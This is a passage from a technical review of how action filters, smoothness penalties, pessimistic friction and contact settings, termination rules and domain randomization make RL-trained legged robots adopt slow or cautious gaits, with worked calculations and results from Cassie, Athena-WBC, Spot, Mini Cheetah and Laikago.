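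The filter's lag also adds to the other delays in the control loop. When a policy pushes against a robot's 3.5 Hz wobble, only the part of the push that opposes the motion damps it, and this part shrinks with the cosine of the total lag. If sensing, computing and motor response already take 30 ms, the lag at 3.5 Hz is 38° and 79% of the push is useful. A 5 Hz filter raises the total lag to 73° and reduces the amplitude to 82%, which leaves 24% useful, so the filter removes more than two thirds of the damping, mostly through lag. This is a rough calculation for a policy that doesn't anticipate the wobble, but it shows why a robot might need a slower gait to stay upright even when the filter hardly changes the size of its steps.

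### A filter in training and a filter added afterward

A policy that trains with the filter can learn to compensate for it, for example by overshooting. With a 5 Hz filter and a new command every 20 ms, requesting 2.1 times the needed change produces the full change by the next command. A policy that trained without the filter has no reason to overshoot. If an engineer adds the filter only on the robot, perhaps as a safety measure, every reaction is delayed in a way the policy never experienced in training. The robot may then wobble or fall, and the engineer may respond by restricting it to slower speeds, even though the policy could handle higher speeds before the filter was added.

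To compensate well for the filter, the policy needs information about the filter's state, because the filtered target depends on past commands as well as the current one. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, gave their policy two seconds of its own past commands and the robot's measured responses. They list the filter among the parts of the system whose behavior the policy can infer from this history.

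Yang and colleagues trained the Jueying quadruped with a filter cut-off of 5 Hz, then lowered it to 3 Hz on the real robot in case the policy sent unexpectedly jerky commands. For the robot's 1.67 Hz trot, this change adds about 11° (18 ms) of lag and reduces the amplitude from 95% to 87%. Jueying coped with the mismatch, but a robot with a faster gait might not. At 3.5 Hz, the same change would raise the lag from 35° to 49° and cut the amplitude from 82% to 65%.

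Training with delay also seems to work for slow machines. In *Sim2Dust*, Orsula, Geist and colleagues (2025) trained a four-wheeled rover to follow a moving target over gravel. They delayed its observations by random amounts of up to 40 ms and its commands by up to 120 ms. On the real rover, their best policy followed a target moving at 25 cm/s with an average position error of 3.6 cm. The target moves 3 cm in 120 ms, so the policy followed it closely despite delays longer than a 5 Hz filter would cause.

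Orsula and colleagues also compared several smoothing filters on this task. Such a comparison has to weigh tracking error against jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because a filter can make a robot look smoother by making it respond late. The rover tolerates delay well because its top speed is only 40 cm/s, it has no flight phase, and it doesn't fall over when a correction comes late. The best filter for it could therefore still be too slow for a running robot.

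### Robots that jump and recover with a filter

Evidence from Jueying and from Cassie, a two-legged robot weighing 31 kg, suggests that a low cut-off does not always suppress dynamic motion.

Yang and colleagues added their filter to stop the policy from exploiting jerky motions that only simulated motors could perform. A real motor cannot follow commands above a certain frequency, called its bandwidth, and they used a first-order filter to imitate this limit. They justified the 5 Hz figure by noting that it was higher than the trot's frequency.

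With the still lower 3 Hz cut-off, the real Jueying tripped three times during one test and recovered each time. It took half a second on average to restore its posture and another 0.4 seconds to return to the trot. It tripped when it took larger steps and its motors, for instance at the hip, reached their torque limits, so the leg couldn't move as intended. A higher cut-off would probably not have helped, because motor torque was the limit in those moments.

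Yang and colleagues also measured the frequencies in the robot's motion. Most were below 1 Hz, with a smaller contribution around 1.67 Hz from the trot, and they conclude that the filter left all useful motion unaffected. That conclusion is too strong, because they recorded a policy that had trained and run with filters, and any faster motion that the filters discouraged would be missing from the data. The measurement shows that this trot is well below the cut-off. It does not show whether Jueying could have learned to gallop without the filter, and they did not test a version without it.

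Li and colleagues trained with and without a filter. Cassie's policy sends targets 33 times a second through a Butterworth filter with a cut-off of 4 Hz, and PD controllers turn the filtered targets into torque 2,000 times a second. The filter described above is a first-order Butterworth filter. Higher-order versions keep the same 71% of amplitude at the cut-off but lag more. The second-order version lags by 90° there, instead of 45°.

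With this filter, the real Cassie jumped 1.4 m forward and, in another test, onto a surface 0.44 m high. Its longest flight lasted 0.58 seconds. It also ran 400 m in 2 minutes 34 seconds. The filter allows such dynamic motions partly because it limits how fast the target changes, while torque depends on the gap between target and joint. The policy can move the target ahead of the joint and hold it there, so the PD controller pushes hard throughout the extension. The policy can also start its commands early, because a planned jump involves no surprise at take-off.

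The push-off in the earlier jump example lasts about an eighth of a second. In that time, a 4 Hz first-order filter passes about 96% of a sudden change, but a 1 Hz filter passes only 54%. The policy could compensate partly by starting earlier or overshooting, up to the limits on its targets. Cassie's jumps show that heavy filtering doesn't always prevent dynamic motion, but a low enough cut-off still could.

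Li and colleagues trained Cassie from scratch to jump in place, once with the filter and once without, keeping all other settings identical. The filter made this dynamic skill easier to learn. Both policies jumped, but the one without the filter earned much less reward, which Li and colleagues attribute to jittering that the policy could not easily damp out by itself.

This experiment covers one task in simulation, and reward is an imperfect measure of a jump. Part of the difference could come from the smoothness reward, which a jittering robot loses even if it jumps just as high. But under Li and colleagues' weights, the smoothness terms make up only about 16% of the maximum reward at this stage of training, so a larger drop would also have to come from worse tracking of the intended motion or episodes that ended early.

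### How a penalty makes standing still the best choice

A filter limits what the policy can do, whereas a penalty changes what is worth doing. A common smoothness penalty charges for the squared change between successive commands:

r_smooth = −c ‖a_t − a_{t−1}‖²

If the policy oscillates a joint's target with amplitude A at frequency f, the average smoothness penalty is proportional to A²f², as long as f is much lower than the command rate. Doubling either the stride frequency or the amplitude therefore quadruples the penalty. The reward for matching a requested speed is usually capped, so beyond some speed the penalty exceeds any reward the robot can get by running.

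Penalties that grow with speed can make a robot stand still when asked to run faster, without it first slowing down gradually. In an invented example, perfect speed tracking earns 1 point per step, and the reward falls off as exp(−(error)²/0.25), with the error in m/s. The combined penalties are 0.1 v² at speed v. If an operator requests 3 m/s, the best policy runs at about 2.9 m/s and earns 0.12 points. At a request of 4 m/s, perfect tracking would earn 1 point but incur a penalty of 1.6. Running slightly slower doesn't avoid the loss, because the tracking reward soon falls faster than the penalty, so the best policy stands still and earns nothing. The change happens at a request of about 3.2 m/s. An engineer who saw the robot run well at 3 m/s and stand still at 3.3 m/s might suspect the motors, even though the simulated motors could have been strong enough for both speeds.

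Penalties can also leave a skill undiscovered, because early attempts that end in falls incur them without earning the task reward.

Without the filter, Li et al. would have had to raise the weight on smoothness to control the jitter. They warn that if this weight makes up too much of the total reward, the robot may settle for standing still and never explore jumping. They offer this as practical advice, and their filter experiment didn't test it because it kept the weights fixed. Shin et al. and Tao et al. also report that penalties made quadrupeds stand still, though these robots later learned to sprint. An engineer who removes a filter to make a robot bolder, then raises the smoothness penalty to get rid of the resulting vibration, could therefore end up with a more timid robot.

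A filter makes quick reactions harder, and a smoothness penalty can also discourage the policy from compensating. To get a full change of target through a 5 Hz filter in 20 ms, the policy has to command 2.1 times that change. If the penalty applies to commands before filtering, it is more than four times as large for this command as for the original change.

### Making waiting costly

Cassie's jump in place shows how much reward a robot can collect by standing still. Li and colleagues reward the policy for keeping the pelvis over the target position, facing the right way and not rotating. Because the robot is meant to land where it started, it can satisfy all three without leaving the ground. Under the paper's weights, these terms give it about 41% of the maximum reward during the 1.66-second jump. For the remaining 20 seconds or so of the episode, it is supposed to stand.

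They addressed this by ending the episode early if the height of Cassie's feet differed too much from that in a hand-animated jump, in which the feet rise to half a meter. An idle robot therefore lost all later reward. Without this rule, the robot tended to stay mostly on the ground, especially early in training. A similar rule ended the episode when the robot strayed too far from its commanded position. In walking and running, that position keeps moving, so a robot that waits too long also loses later reward.

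Li and colleagues also introduced the smoothness terms gradually. The weight on changes of command was zero in the first stage of jump training and 10 in the later stages, once the policy could jump. This order lets the policy learn the skill before it has to perform it smoothly.

An engineer can also penalize waiting directly. In the earlier example of the robot at a gap, a high effort penalty left the jump worth 2.5 points and stopping worth 3. Subtracting one point for stopping makes the jump the better choice again. But too large a penalty makes the robot reckless. If stopping earned nothing, the robot with the lower effort penalty of 2 would attempt the jump even if it failed half the time, because the jump's expected reward would be 0.5 points.

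Another option is to protect the gait from later penalties. In *CoRe-MoE*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) first trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk and run on flat ground. They penalized large or abrupt joint motions, but also rewarded the robot for resembling recorded human walking or running, a reward it could not earn by standing still. They then froze that policy and trained a second one to add corrections for stairs, slopes and obstacles. These corrections were scaled to half size for the legs and a tenth for the upper body. The second stage kept the penalty but dropped the reward for human-like motion. Since the penalty could no longer alter the original policy, it was less able to suppress running. The real G1 both walked and ran over varied terrain, though Huang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the penalty.

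### Athena-WBC and the capability bottleneck

The most detailed measurements of how much penalties reduce performance come from a humanoid that imitates recorded human motion. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an 80 kg humanoid from XPENG and about 55,000 motion clips totaling 176 hours. Their baseline was their own version of SONIC, a published training method for this task. It learned most clips but still failed on some fast transitions, such as sudden changes of direction, and on some poses that demand careful balance.

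The usual response is to practice the failed motions more. Jiang and colleagues found that some failures persisted even when a policy trained only on the failed clips. They call this a capability bottleneck. A clip exposes one if

- it remains unsolved when the training method stays the same and only the choice of practice data changes, and
- it becomes solvable when something else about the method changes, such as the reward, the curriculum or the information available to the policy.

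They set aside clips that contain recording errors or clearly exceed the robot's abilities. The definition depends on the robot, simulator, success test and amount of training. It separates a lack of practice from a problem with the training method, but it doesn't identify which part of the method is responsible.

Their main suspect was the reward, which they divide into four parts:

r = r_track + r_phys + r_effort + r_temp

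The first term rewards imitation. The second, r_phys, penalizes foot slip and exceeding limits on joint position, speed and torque. Jiang and colleagues regard these as feasibility penalties, which keep the policy within what the robot can do. The effort term penalizes torque, joint speed and joint acceleration, and r_temp penalizes rapid changes in command or torque. They regard both terms as conservative preferences, since the terms favor gentle motions among those the robot could perform.

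They then removed the effort and smoothness penalties but kept the feasibility penalties. The test used 227 motions that the policies had not trained on, including walking at different speeds, turning, squatting and picking up objects. A run failed if at any moment the robot's height was off by more than 20 cm, its heading by more than 0.5 radians, or any tracked body part by more than 50 cm. "Action rate" in the table is the average squared change between successive commands, so a higher value means rougher control.

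| Policy | Success on hard motions (%) | Action rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with all penalties | 91.8 | 0.54 |
| No effort or smoothness penalties | 95.3 | 1.46 |
| No such penalties, smoothness added to the training loss | 93.4 | 0.56 |
| Student of one general teacher | 94.6 | 0.56 |
| Student of three teachers | 93.0 | 0.66 |
| Final policy, after further training of that student | 94.9 | 1.03 |

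Removing the penalties raised success on the 227 motions from 91.8% to 95.3%, a gain of about eight motions that eliminated about 43% of the failures. On an easier set, success also rose, from 98.2% to 99.5%. Each figure is an average over three training runs, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how much the success rates varied between runs, so small differences in the table may be chance.

The improvement came with a lot of vibration. The action rate nearly tripled, and the share of command activity between 8 and 25 Hz rose from 0.9% to 6.3%. Commands were rougher in 4,309 of 4,319 test clips, including easy ones. Jiang and colleagues consider this policy unfit for a real robot. The penalties had therefore both discouraged bold motions that the robot might manage and blocked vibration that it probably could not. The division into feasibility and preference is useful, but a smoothness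 penalty can belong to both categories.

To separate the two jobs, Jiang and colleagues took smoothness out of the reward and put it into the training loss, the quantity that the learning algorithm minimizes when it adjusts the neural network. Their loss term is proportional to

‖μ_{t+1} − 2μ_t + μ_{t−1}‖²

where μ is the policy's average command. This measures how much the change of command itself changes. Consider a target that rises steadily by 0.1 radians per step and another that jumps back and forth by 0.1 radians. The ordinary smoothness penalty charges both 0.01 per step. The new term charges nothing for the steady sweep and 0.04, before weighting, for the zigzag. It can therefore allow a fast kick while suppressing jitter.

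With this term, the action rate returned almost to the baseline level, at 0.56, and success was 93.4%. A little under half of the original gain remained without the extra vibration. The rest may have depended on vibration, or the new term may have also suppressed some useful motion. A version that penalized command changes in the loss, more like the ordinary penalty, had similar success at 93.3% but a higher action rate of 0.85.

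Moving smoothness into the loss can still leave a policy over-cautious. Yang and colleagues had earlier added a term to Jueying's training loss that pulls each target angle toward the measured angle, which reduces torque. They chose the loss because it affects the policy within the first few updates, before the algorithm has learned to predict future reward. If the term's weight is too high, this early effect could also discourage forceful motion before the policy has learned that it is useful.

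The student of one general teacher complicates the penalty explanation more seriously. The teacher is a policy trained with exact information from the simulator, which a real robot would lack, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's commands from the robot's own sensors. This student reached 94.6% with an action rate of 0.56, recovering 80% of the gain from removing the penalties while remaining almost as smooth as the baseline. Its teacher appears to have trained with the effort and smoothness penalties still in place. If so, most of these motions still increased total reward despite the penalties, but the penalties made them hard for a policy with limited information to discover. Better information during training was enough to find them.

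The full method used two more teachers, both trained on the clips that the general teacher had failed. One was for fast motions and trained without effort and smoothness penalties. The other was for balance and began in weakened gravity, which gave it time to learn before falling. Gravity was then raised to normal. The student trained by all three teachers did best on the difficult balance clips in the training set, with 94.7% success against 90.6% for the baseline, but it did worse on the hard unseen motions than the student trained by the general teacher alone. Further reinforcement learning produced the final policy, which reached 94.9% with an action rate of 1.03.

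The final policy was nearly twice as rough as the student of one teacher, and its success rate was only 0.3 percentage points higher, a difference of less than one motion out of 227. Accuracy is a better argument for it, since its average position error was 65 mm instead of 68 mm. It also had a new fault, a slow sway in some clips. Both versions of the loss penalize differences between neighboring commands, which are tiny in a slow sway, and increasing their weight did not remove the sway.

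Persistent failures could have other causes. Jiang and colleagues discuss OmniTrack, which first corrects the recorded motions so that the simulated robot can physically perform them. A single policy then learned many difficult motions. On the XPENG robot, a similar correction did not reliably solve the hardest clips. Jiang and colleagues also note that their computing power was limited, so a baseline with all its penalties might catch up with longer training.

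These success rates and action rates all come from simulation. Jiang and colleagues had begun trials on the physical humanoid but report no systematic measurements from it, so "feasible" here means feasible for the simulated robot. A motion that appears only without the penalties could be a skill that the penalties had suppressed or an exploit of the simulator, and the large increase in vibration makes an exploit a real possibility. The smoother variants are more promising for a hardware test, particularly the student of one teacher, which stayed smooth with very little loss of success.

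## Pessimistic friction and contact

Contact settings determine how much of a leg's push the simulated ground returns. They act on the training environment, unlike torque limits, filters and penalties, which act on the robot.

### What a simulator computes at a contact

While a simulated foot touches the floor, the physics engine calculates a contact force at every time step, using a few numbers that engineers choose.

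The friction coefficient μ limits the sideways force a foot can exert on the floor to μ times the force pressing the foot down. With 100 N pressing down, the limit is 30 N at μ = 0.3 and 100 N at μ = 1.0. Beyond the limit, the foot slides. A pessimistic μ is lower than the μ of the floors the robot will walk on.

Restitution is the ratio of a foot's speed just after an impact to its speed just before, so 0 means no bounce and 1 means a full bounce. Whether a high or low value is pessimistic depends on the task. Bounce hurts a runner because the foot loses its grip right after touchdown, but it also returns energy that a jumper would otherwise have to supply. A rigid object dropped from 15 cm rebounds to 0.6 cm at a restitution of 0.2 and to the full 15 cm at 1.0. *SRL* (2026) trained a jumping biped with values from 0.2 to 1.0, so every episode included some bounce. Even so, the simulated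 robot reached 12.7 cm, about 15% less than the real one. That comparison covers the whole simulator, so it doesn't show what bounce contributed.

Contact stiffness determines how far a foot sinks into the simulated ground. MuJoCo models a contact as a spring and damper, with a time constant that sets how quickly they push two bodies apart. *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied this constant from 0.02 to 0.4 to make the ground under a humanoid range from stiff to springy. In a simple spring and damper with fixed mass and damping ratio, the resting depth grows as the square of the time constant, so the foot would sink roughly 400 times deeper at the top of that range than at the bottom. Some engines also let surfaces overlap by a small set depth before pushing them apart. Simulated ground that is softer than the real floor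 absorbs part of each push, though it also cushions landings.

Even small errors in stiffness, friction or terrain shape can change ground forces and step timing enough to destabilize a working policy, according to the review *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). Engineers commonly respond by training policies across a wide range of values. *CTBC* (2025), which trained a wheeled biped to climb obstacles without seeing them, used friction from 0.2 to 1.6 and restitution from 0 to 1 to compensate for simplified contact physics.

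A reward penalty can also compensate for a contact effect that the simulator lacks. The simulator that Shin and colleagues used for KAIST Hound has hard contacts without bounce, so they penalized the squared vertical speed of each foot just before touchdown. With their weights, the penalty for a foot landing at 1 m/s equals the maximum forward-speed reward for one time step, and the penalty at 2 m/s is four times as large. Hound still ran at 6.5 m/s with this penalty.

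### Why low friction favors short steps

Suppose the ground force points along the leg, from the foot toward the hip. If the foot is a distance x ahead of or behind a hip at height h, the ratio of sideways to vertical force is x/h. Friction allows a ratio of at most μ, so

x ≤ μh

and the foot can travel at most 2μh under the hip while it is on the ground. At h = 0.3 m, that is 0.18 m for μ = 0.3 and 0.6 m for μ = 1.0. The second figure may exceed what the leg can reach. A leg that extends to 0.4 m can put its foot only 0.26 m to either side, so friction above about 0.88 would not lengthen its steps.

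If each foot spends half of every stride on the ground, the body advances per stride by twice the distance the foot moves backward relative to the body. To move at 1.5 m/s, the robot then has to take 4.2 strides per second at μ = 0.3, but only 2.1 at μ = 0.6.

Short steps can also limit a robot's speed. In *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) restricted the hip movement of a six-legged robot to 40°, 25° and 15°. As the range shrank, the legs had to swing faster to maintain the same speed, and when the range was too small, the joint speed limit kept the robot from reaching that speed. A penalty on squared joint acceleration has a similar effect, because halving the stride at a fixed speed doubles the stride frequency and roughly quadruples the penalty.

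This is a simplified static picture, and it overstates the limit. A hip motor can tilt the ground force away from the line of the leg, which keeps the foot from slipping at a longer reach. With a vertical load N on the foot, the torque needed is

τ_hip = N(x − μh)

The Mini Cheetah, a quadruped from MIT, weighs 9 kg, stands 30 cm tall and has motors that deliver up to 17 N·m. When two legs carry its weight, each bears about 44 N. Placing a foot 20 cm ahead of the hip with a friction coefficient of 0.3 would take about 5 N·m of hip torque, well within the motor's range. Low friction therefore increases the hip torque needed for long steps but doesn't necessarily rule them out.

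The limit on acceleration is harder to avoid. Over a whole stride on level ground, the average vertical force equals the robot's weight, so the average horizontal acceleration cannot exceed μg. Turning draws on the same allowance. A robot moving at speed v and turning at rate ω accelerates sideways at vω, which gives

vω ≤ μg

| μ | Foot travel under a 0.3 m hip (m) | Highest acceleration (m/s²) | Distance needed to reach 5 m/s (m) | Fastest turn at 3 m/s (rad/s) |
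|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 9.8 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

None of this limits the speed of steady running in a straight line, which requires almost no net horizontal force. A running jump also needs little friction because the robot already has its forward speed at take-off, whereas a standing jump relies on friction to gain that speed. If the legs push down at 2.5 times body weight over 15 cm, as in the earlier gap example, a point mass starting from rest can cover 0.45 m at μ = 0.3 and 0.9 m at μ = 0.6.

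### A fixed low value and a range that includes one

If every training episode uses a friction coefficient of 0.3, the simulated robot cannot turn at 2 rad/s while moving at 3 m/s, however long training lasts. If the coefficient instead varies uniformly between 0.3 and 1.0, the turn fails in about 44% of episodes and is possible in the rest. Whether the policy attempts this risky turn then depends on the reward and on whether the policy can estimate the floor's friction.

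A friction range that includes low values need not prevent a robot from learning to run. When training Spot, Miller and colleagues drew static friction from 0.3 to 1.0 and dynamic friction, which applies once a foot is sliding, from 0.3 to 0.8, keeping each value fixed for an episode. The resulting policy still reached 5.2 m/s in a flying trot (a trot with a flight phase). This is consistent with the mechanics, since running straight requires little friction. Hard turns require more. The training commands went up to 5.5 m/s forward and 2 rad/s of turning, and following both at once would require a friction coefficient of 1.12, higher than in any episode.

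Miller and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on higher-friction ground, so the low friction values might have made Spot somewhat slower or less agile, even though they did not prevent a flight phase.

Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the Mini Cheetah with an even lower minimum friction, varying friction from 0.05 to 4.0 and restitution from 0 to 1. The real robot reached 3.9 m/s on flat ground and averaged 3.4 m/s over a 10 m dash on grass. The friction range as a whole is less pessimistic than its minimum. If they sampled it evenly, only about 6% of episodes had friction below 0.3, and about three quarters had friction above 1.0.

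Margolis and colleagues trained a policy that could adjust to the floor. They first trained a teacher policy that received the true friction and other hidden properties. A second network estimates the teacher's internal summary of those properties from the last 15 observations, about 0.3 seconds of movement, so the robot can run one way on ice and another on grass. They argue that a policy that can't adjust learns conservative behavior because it must use one strategy everywhere, though they rely on earlier work for that claim.

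Their experiments also suggest that a robot might fail to run because its training commands are too demanding. Training failed when they sampled commands uniformly from forward speeds up to 4 m/s and turning rates up to 5 rad/s. The most extreme combination needs a friction coefficient of about 2, more than most floors provide. Training succeeded once they started with gentle commands and added harder ones close to those the robot could already follow. For a similar failure, removing physically impossible turns from the commands is a better remedy than raising the friction.

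### What experiments on contact have found

The clearest description of how low friction changes a gait comes from computer animation. *AdaptNet* (2023) retrained simulated human characters that could already walk and run at μ = 1 on an icy floor, with μ = 0.35 for running and μ = 0.15 for walking. The retrained runner lowered its body, took quick steps and slid on its feet to change direction. The retrained walker was "more cautious" and tended to stop and turn in place, whereas the original had turned in a wide arc without slowing down.

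Mechanics predicts these changes, and they suit ice. They would be over-cautious only on a floor with better grip. *AdaptNet* describes the gaits without measuring step length or speed, and its characters also earned reward for resembling recorded human motion, which a robot's training may not include. The runner kept running with friction at 0.35, close to the bottom of Spot's range.

Softer ground also seems to shorten strides. *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface* (2026) compared simulated gaits on rigid ground and on a model of lunar soil. The gait for rigid ground used wider strides, which the researchers attribute to the strong, immediate reaction that helps the foot find a hold. Training directly on the soil model failed with the same reward settings, so they started from a policy trained on rigid ground for 800 episodes. That policy already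 took wide strides, so the narrower ones probably came from the soil model. But the soil model also resists the foot as it lifts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of stiffness. For a robot bound for the Moon, the soft setting may well be accurate. The failed first attempt suggests that harsh contact settings can keep a policy from learning even basic walking.

Other experiments found that harsher contact does little damage, or measured something other than gait. *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data* (2024) changed the usual friction of 0.6 in its quadruped simulations to 0.3 or 0.8, and softened the contact by raising the time constant from 0.02 to 0.06 or 0.12. Training still went well, but the paper reported training performance, which could hide a change in stride. *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot* (2025) widened the friction range for Sony's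 robot dog Aibo from 0.4–0.7 to 0.2–0.9 and varied terrain height. Aibo became more robust and stayed fairly quiet. Because the friction range grew at both ends and the terrain changed too, this result is weak evidence about the effect of low friction alone.

The Aibo experiments did produce a robot that would not walk at all, but this was because the researchers had removed the foot switches that detect contact. Short, quick steps can also have other causes. Morgenstein and colleagues observe that in light robots, random variation in target angles causes a rapid stutter early in training, which soon turns into rapid footsteps. A policy that stopped improving at that stage might shuffle even on a floor with perfect grip.

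In one case, assuming lower friction made a robot's steps longer. Wang and colleagues covered foam padding with oil-coated plastic and ran their six-legged robot over it with a controller that limits how hard each foot may push sideways. The limit depends on an assumed friction coefficient μ, which they set to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 while leaving the trained policy unchanged. Without the limit, a foot slipped 6 mm and each stride gained only 0.18 m. Lower assumed values reduced the slip, so less of each push was wasted and the effective step was longer. These low values were not pessimistic, because the true μ of an oily surface is also low.

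Applying the caution at deployment also keeps it out of training, where it could remove skills. In simulation, Wang and colleagues' constrained controller reached 2.3 m/s, compared with 2.4 m/s for an unconstrained policy trained by another method. Over twenty trials on slopes and stairs, they counted 3 slips, collisions or excessive torques with the constraints and 14 without. Another way to avoid harsh contact in training is to disturb the robot's joint torques, as *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) did. Policies from every repeated training run kept the simulated humanoid walking on uneven ground with a contact time constant of 0.1, which it had never encountered.

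None of these experiments isolates pessimistic contact as the cause of shuffling in a real robot. The mechanism is clear, but no one appears to have measured the size of its effect. Researchers could do so by training otherwise identical policies at several fixed friction values, running them all on the same floor of known friction, and recording stride length, speed and turning rate. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) used a similar design for foot stiffness, training a separate policy for each value and testing it at the others.

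### Episodes that end at a touch

Besides setting the contact forces, engineers decide which contacts the robot is allowed to make. For example, Spot's training episodes ended when its body or legs hit the ground. Such a rule avoids spending computing time on falls the robot can't recover from and keeps it from learning to drag itself along on its shins.

Conservative simulator settings can also forbid useful contacts. A robot climbing onto a tall box might rest a knee on the edge for half a second while it pulls up its other legs. Suppose the robot earns one point per second in a 20-second episode and five more for reaching the top. If any knee contact ends the episode and the knee touches at the 5-second mark, the robot loses the remaining 15 points and the chance to earn the bonus. The physics engine could simulate the whole climb, but the episode always ends at the first knee contact,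 so the policy cannot learn what comes next.

The rule also makes slippery ground more dangerous in training, because a small slip that brings a knee down counts as a complete failure. Real robots can survive such slips. When Miller and colleagues ran Spot on soaped plexiglass, it stayed upright after one of its knees hit the ground, which would have ended a training episode. Spot evidently had not practiced this kind of recovery. Miller and colleagues did not train a version without the rule, so the rule's effect on Spot's caution is unknown.

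Ending episodes based on posture allows more unusual contacts. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) trained a humanoid to imitate recorded motions and ended an episode when the height of its body, a hand or an ankle differed from the recording by more than 25 cm, or when its tilt differed too much. Contact alone did not end an episode, so the robot could practice kneeling or leaning on a hand if the recorded person did so. This rule is also conservative in one way, since it would end the episode if the robot avoided a fall by crouching 30 cm lower than the recording.

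## Wide randomization and the price of robustness

A policy trained with domain randomization has to work across many simulator settings, often without observing which ones are in effect. That uncertainty can make a cautious gait the best choice, even if a bolder one would work on the real robot.

### Why a policy hedges

Suppose a robot can use either of two gaits. A bold gait earns 10 points on grippy ground and −20 on slippery ground, where the robot falls. A timid gait earns 4 on both. If the ground is grippy with probability p, the bold gait averages

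10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

The bold gait's average score exceeds 4 only if p is above 0.8. At even odds, the bold gait averages −5 and the timid one 4, so training favors the timid gait. If the real floor is always grippy, the robot earns 4 points when it could have earned 10.

If the policy can sense the surface, it can use the bold gait on grippy ground and the timid gait on slippery ground, which averages 7 when the two surfaces are equally likely. The training worlds vary as much as before, so the earlier caution on grippy ground came from the policy's inability to sense that variation.

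Sensing helps only if it is fairly accurate. If the policy identifies the surface correctly with probability a, acting on its guess averages 15a − 8 points at even odds, which beats the timid gait only if a is above 0.8. A robot that guesses right three times in four should therefore ignore its guess and use the timid gait.

Few robots can measure friction directly, but a policy with memory can infer it from recent movement, as the Mini Cheetah's did. Inference takes time, but the loss in performance can be small. A robot that walks cautiously for the first tenth of each episode, until it has inferred the friction, still averages 6.7 points. A more serious problem is that a cautious gait may never push hard enough to reveal how much grip there is, in which case memory doesn't help.

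### Average-case and worst-case training

Write ξ for the physical parameters of one simulated world and J(θ, ξ) for the expected total reward in that world of a policy with parameters θ. Ordinary domain randomization maximizes the average over worlds:

max_θ E_ξ[J(θ, ξ)]

Worst-case training maximizes the reward in whichever world is hardest for the policy:

max_θ min_ξ J(θ, ξ)

The worst-case objective doesn't depend on how likely each world is. In the example, it selects the timid gait even if 99% of floors are grippy and the bold gait averages 9.7 points. The average-case objective would select the bold gait at those odds. Under that objective, wide randomization produces caution only when the bad worlds are common enough, or the failures in them severe enough, to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

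A compromise can also be a middle value that isn't cautious. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) describes a catapult that stands on either Mars or Venus. Someone has to choose one spring extension, without knowing the planet, so that the expected shot goes as low as possible. The best choice is a weighted average of the best extensions for the two planets, so it is ideal on neither.

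EPOpt (Ensemble Policy Optimization) lies between the two objectives. It maximizes conditional value at risk, the average reward over the worst fraction of cases. Suppose that fraction is 10% and 5% of floors are slippery. Half of the bold gait's worst cases then score −20 and the other half 10, for an average of −5. The timid gait scores higher on this objective, although the bold one averages 8.5 over all floors. The bold gait would score higher only if fewer than 2% of floors were slippery.

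Muratore and colleagues found this trade-off in two simulated tasks, balancing a ball at the center of a tilting plate and keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. EPOpt performed somewhat worse near the normal parameter values but better in hard conditions, such as low friction. The researchers attribute this to EPOpt's objective, which trains for bad cases. These tasks give little indication of how much performance a running robot would lose.

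Their own method, SPOTA, keeps the average-case objective and addresses a different problem, overfitting to the training worlds. Training can sample only a limited number of worlds, and a policy can learn peculiarities of that sample, so its score there overestimates how well it will do in new worlds from the same range. SPOTA trains a candidate policy on one sample, then trains several reference policies on fresh samples, starting each from the candidate. If the references do much better than the candidate in their own worlds, the candidate was too specialized, and SPOTA starts again with more worlds. Drawing more worlds from the same range makes this overfitting harder, while widening the range is a separate decision that gives the policy new dangers to hedge against.

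The policies trained with randomization transferred to the physical machines in most cases. Those trained on a single model failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole, although they had solved both tasks in simulation. A team that skips randomization to avoid over-cautious behavior may get a policy that doesn't work on the physical robot at all.

### A slower trot on the Laikago

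Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of how randomization degrades a walking robot's performance. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, they trained Laikago, a quadruped made by Unitree, in Isaac Gym to follow rough sketches of several gaits, including a trot and a pace (in which both legs on one side swing together). Their default policies used no randomization, but the real robot still trotted and paced. While trotting, it carried an extra 10 kg and tolerated a delay of 16 ms.

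They then trained the trot again with randomization. Its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, a loss of 18%, both in simulation and on the real robot. Elsewhere in the paper they varied four quantities:

- body mass, from 80% to 120% of its default
- inertia, from 50% to 150% of its default
- the stiffness gain, by up to 20 N·m per radian either way
- delay, from 0 to 20 ms

The slower trot was probably trained with these ranges. If so, the simulated conditions were much harsher than the real ones, and a slower gait was a reasonable response. The robot's actual delay was typically under 4 ms, and the manufacturer's figure for body mass is typically accurate to within 5%. The gain range went down to 20 N·m per radian, half the default of 40, but the robot fell with the original trot when the gain dropped below about 27.

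Xie and colleagues report one speed for each version, with no spread over repeated training runs. They also changed all four quantities together, so their experiment can't show which range slowed the robot.

They also tested how randomization affected robustness by measuring the longest delay and the strongest steady sideways push that simulated robots could withstand. They used two altered designs, a pace whose policy received no estimate of the body's velocity and a trot with a stiffness gain of 160 instead of 40. Each figure below is an average over three policies, with the standard deviation.

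| Policy | Longest delay (ms) | Strongest push (N) | Worked on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, default | 17 ± 1 | 43 ± 2 | Yes |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 12 ± 2 | 22 ± 0 | No |
| Pace, no velocity estimate, randomized | 38 ± 2 | 13 ± 5 | No |
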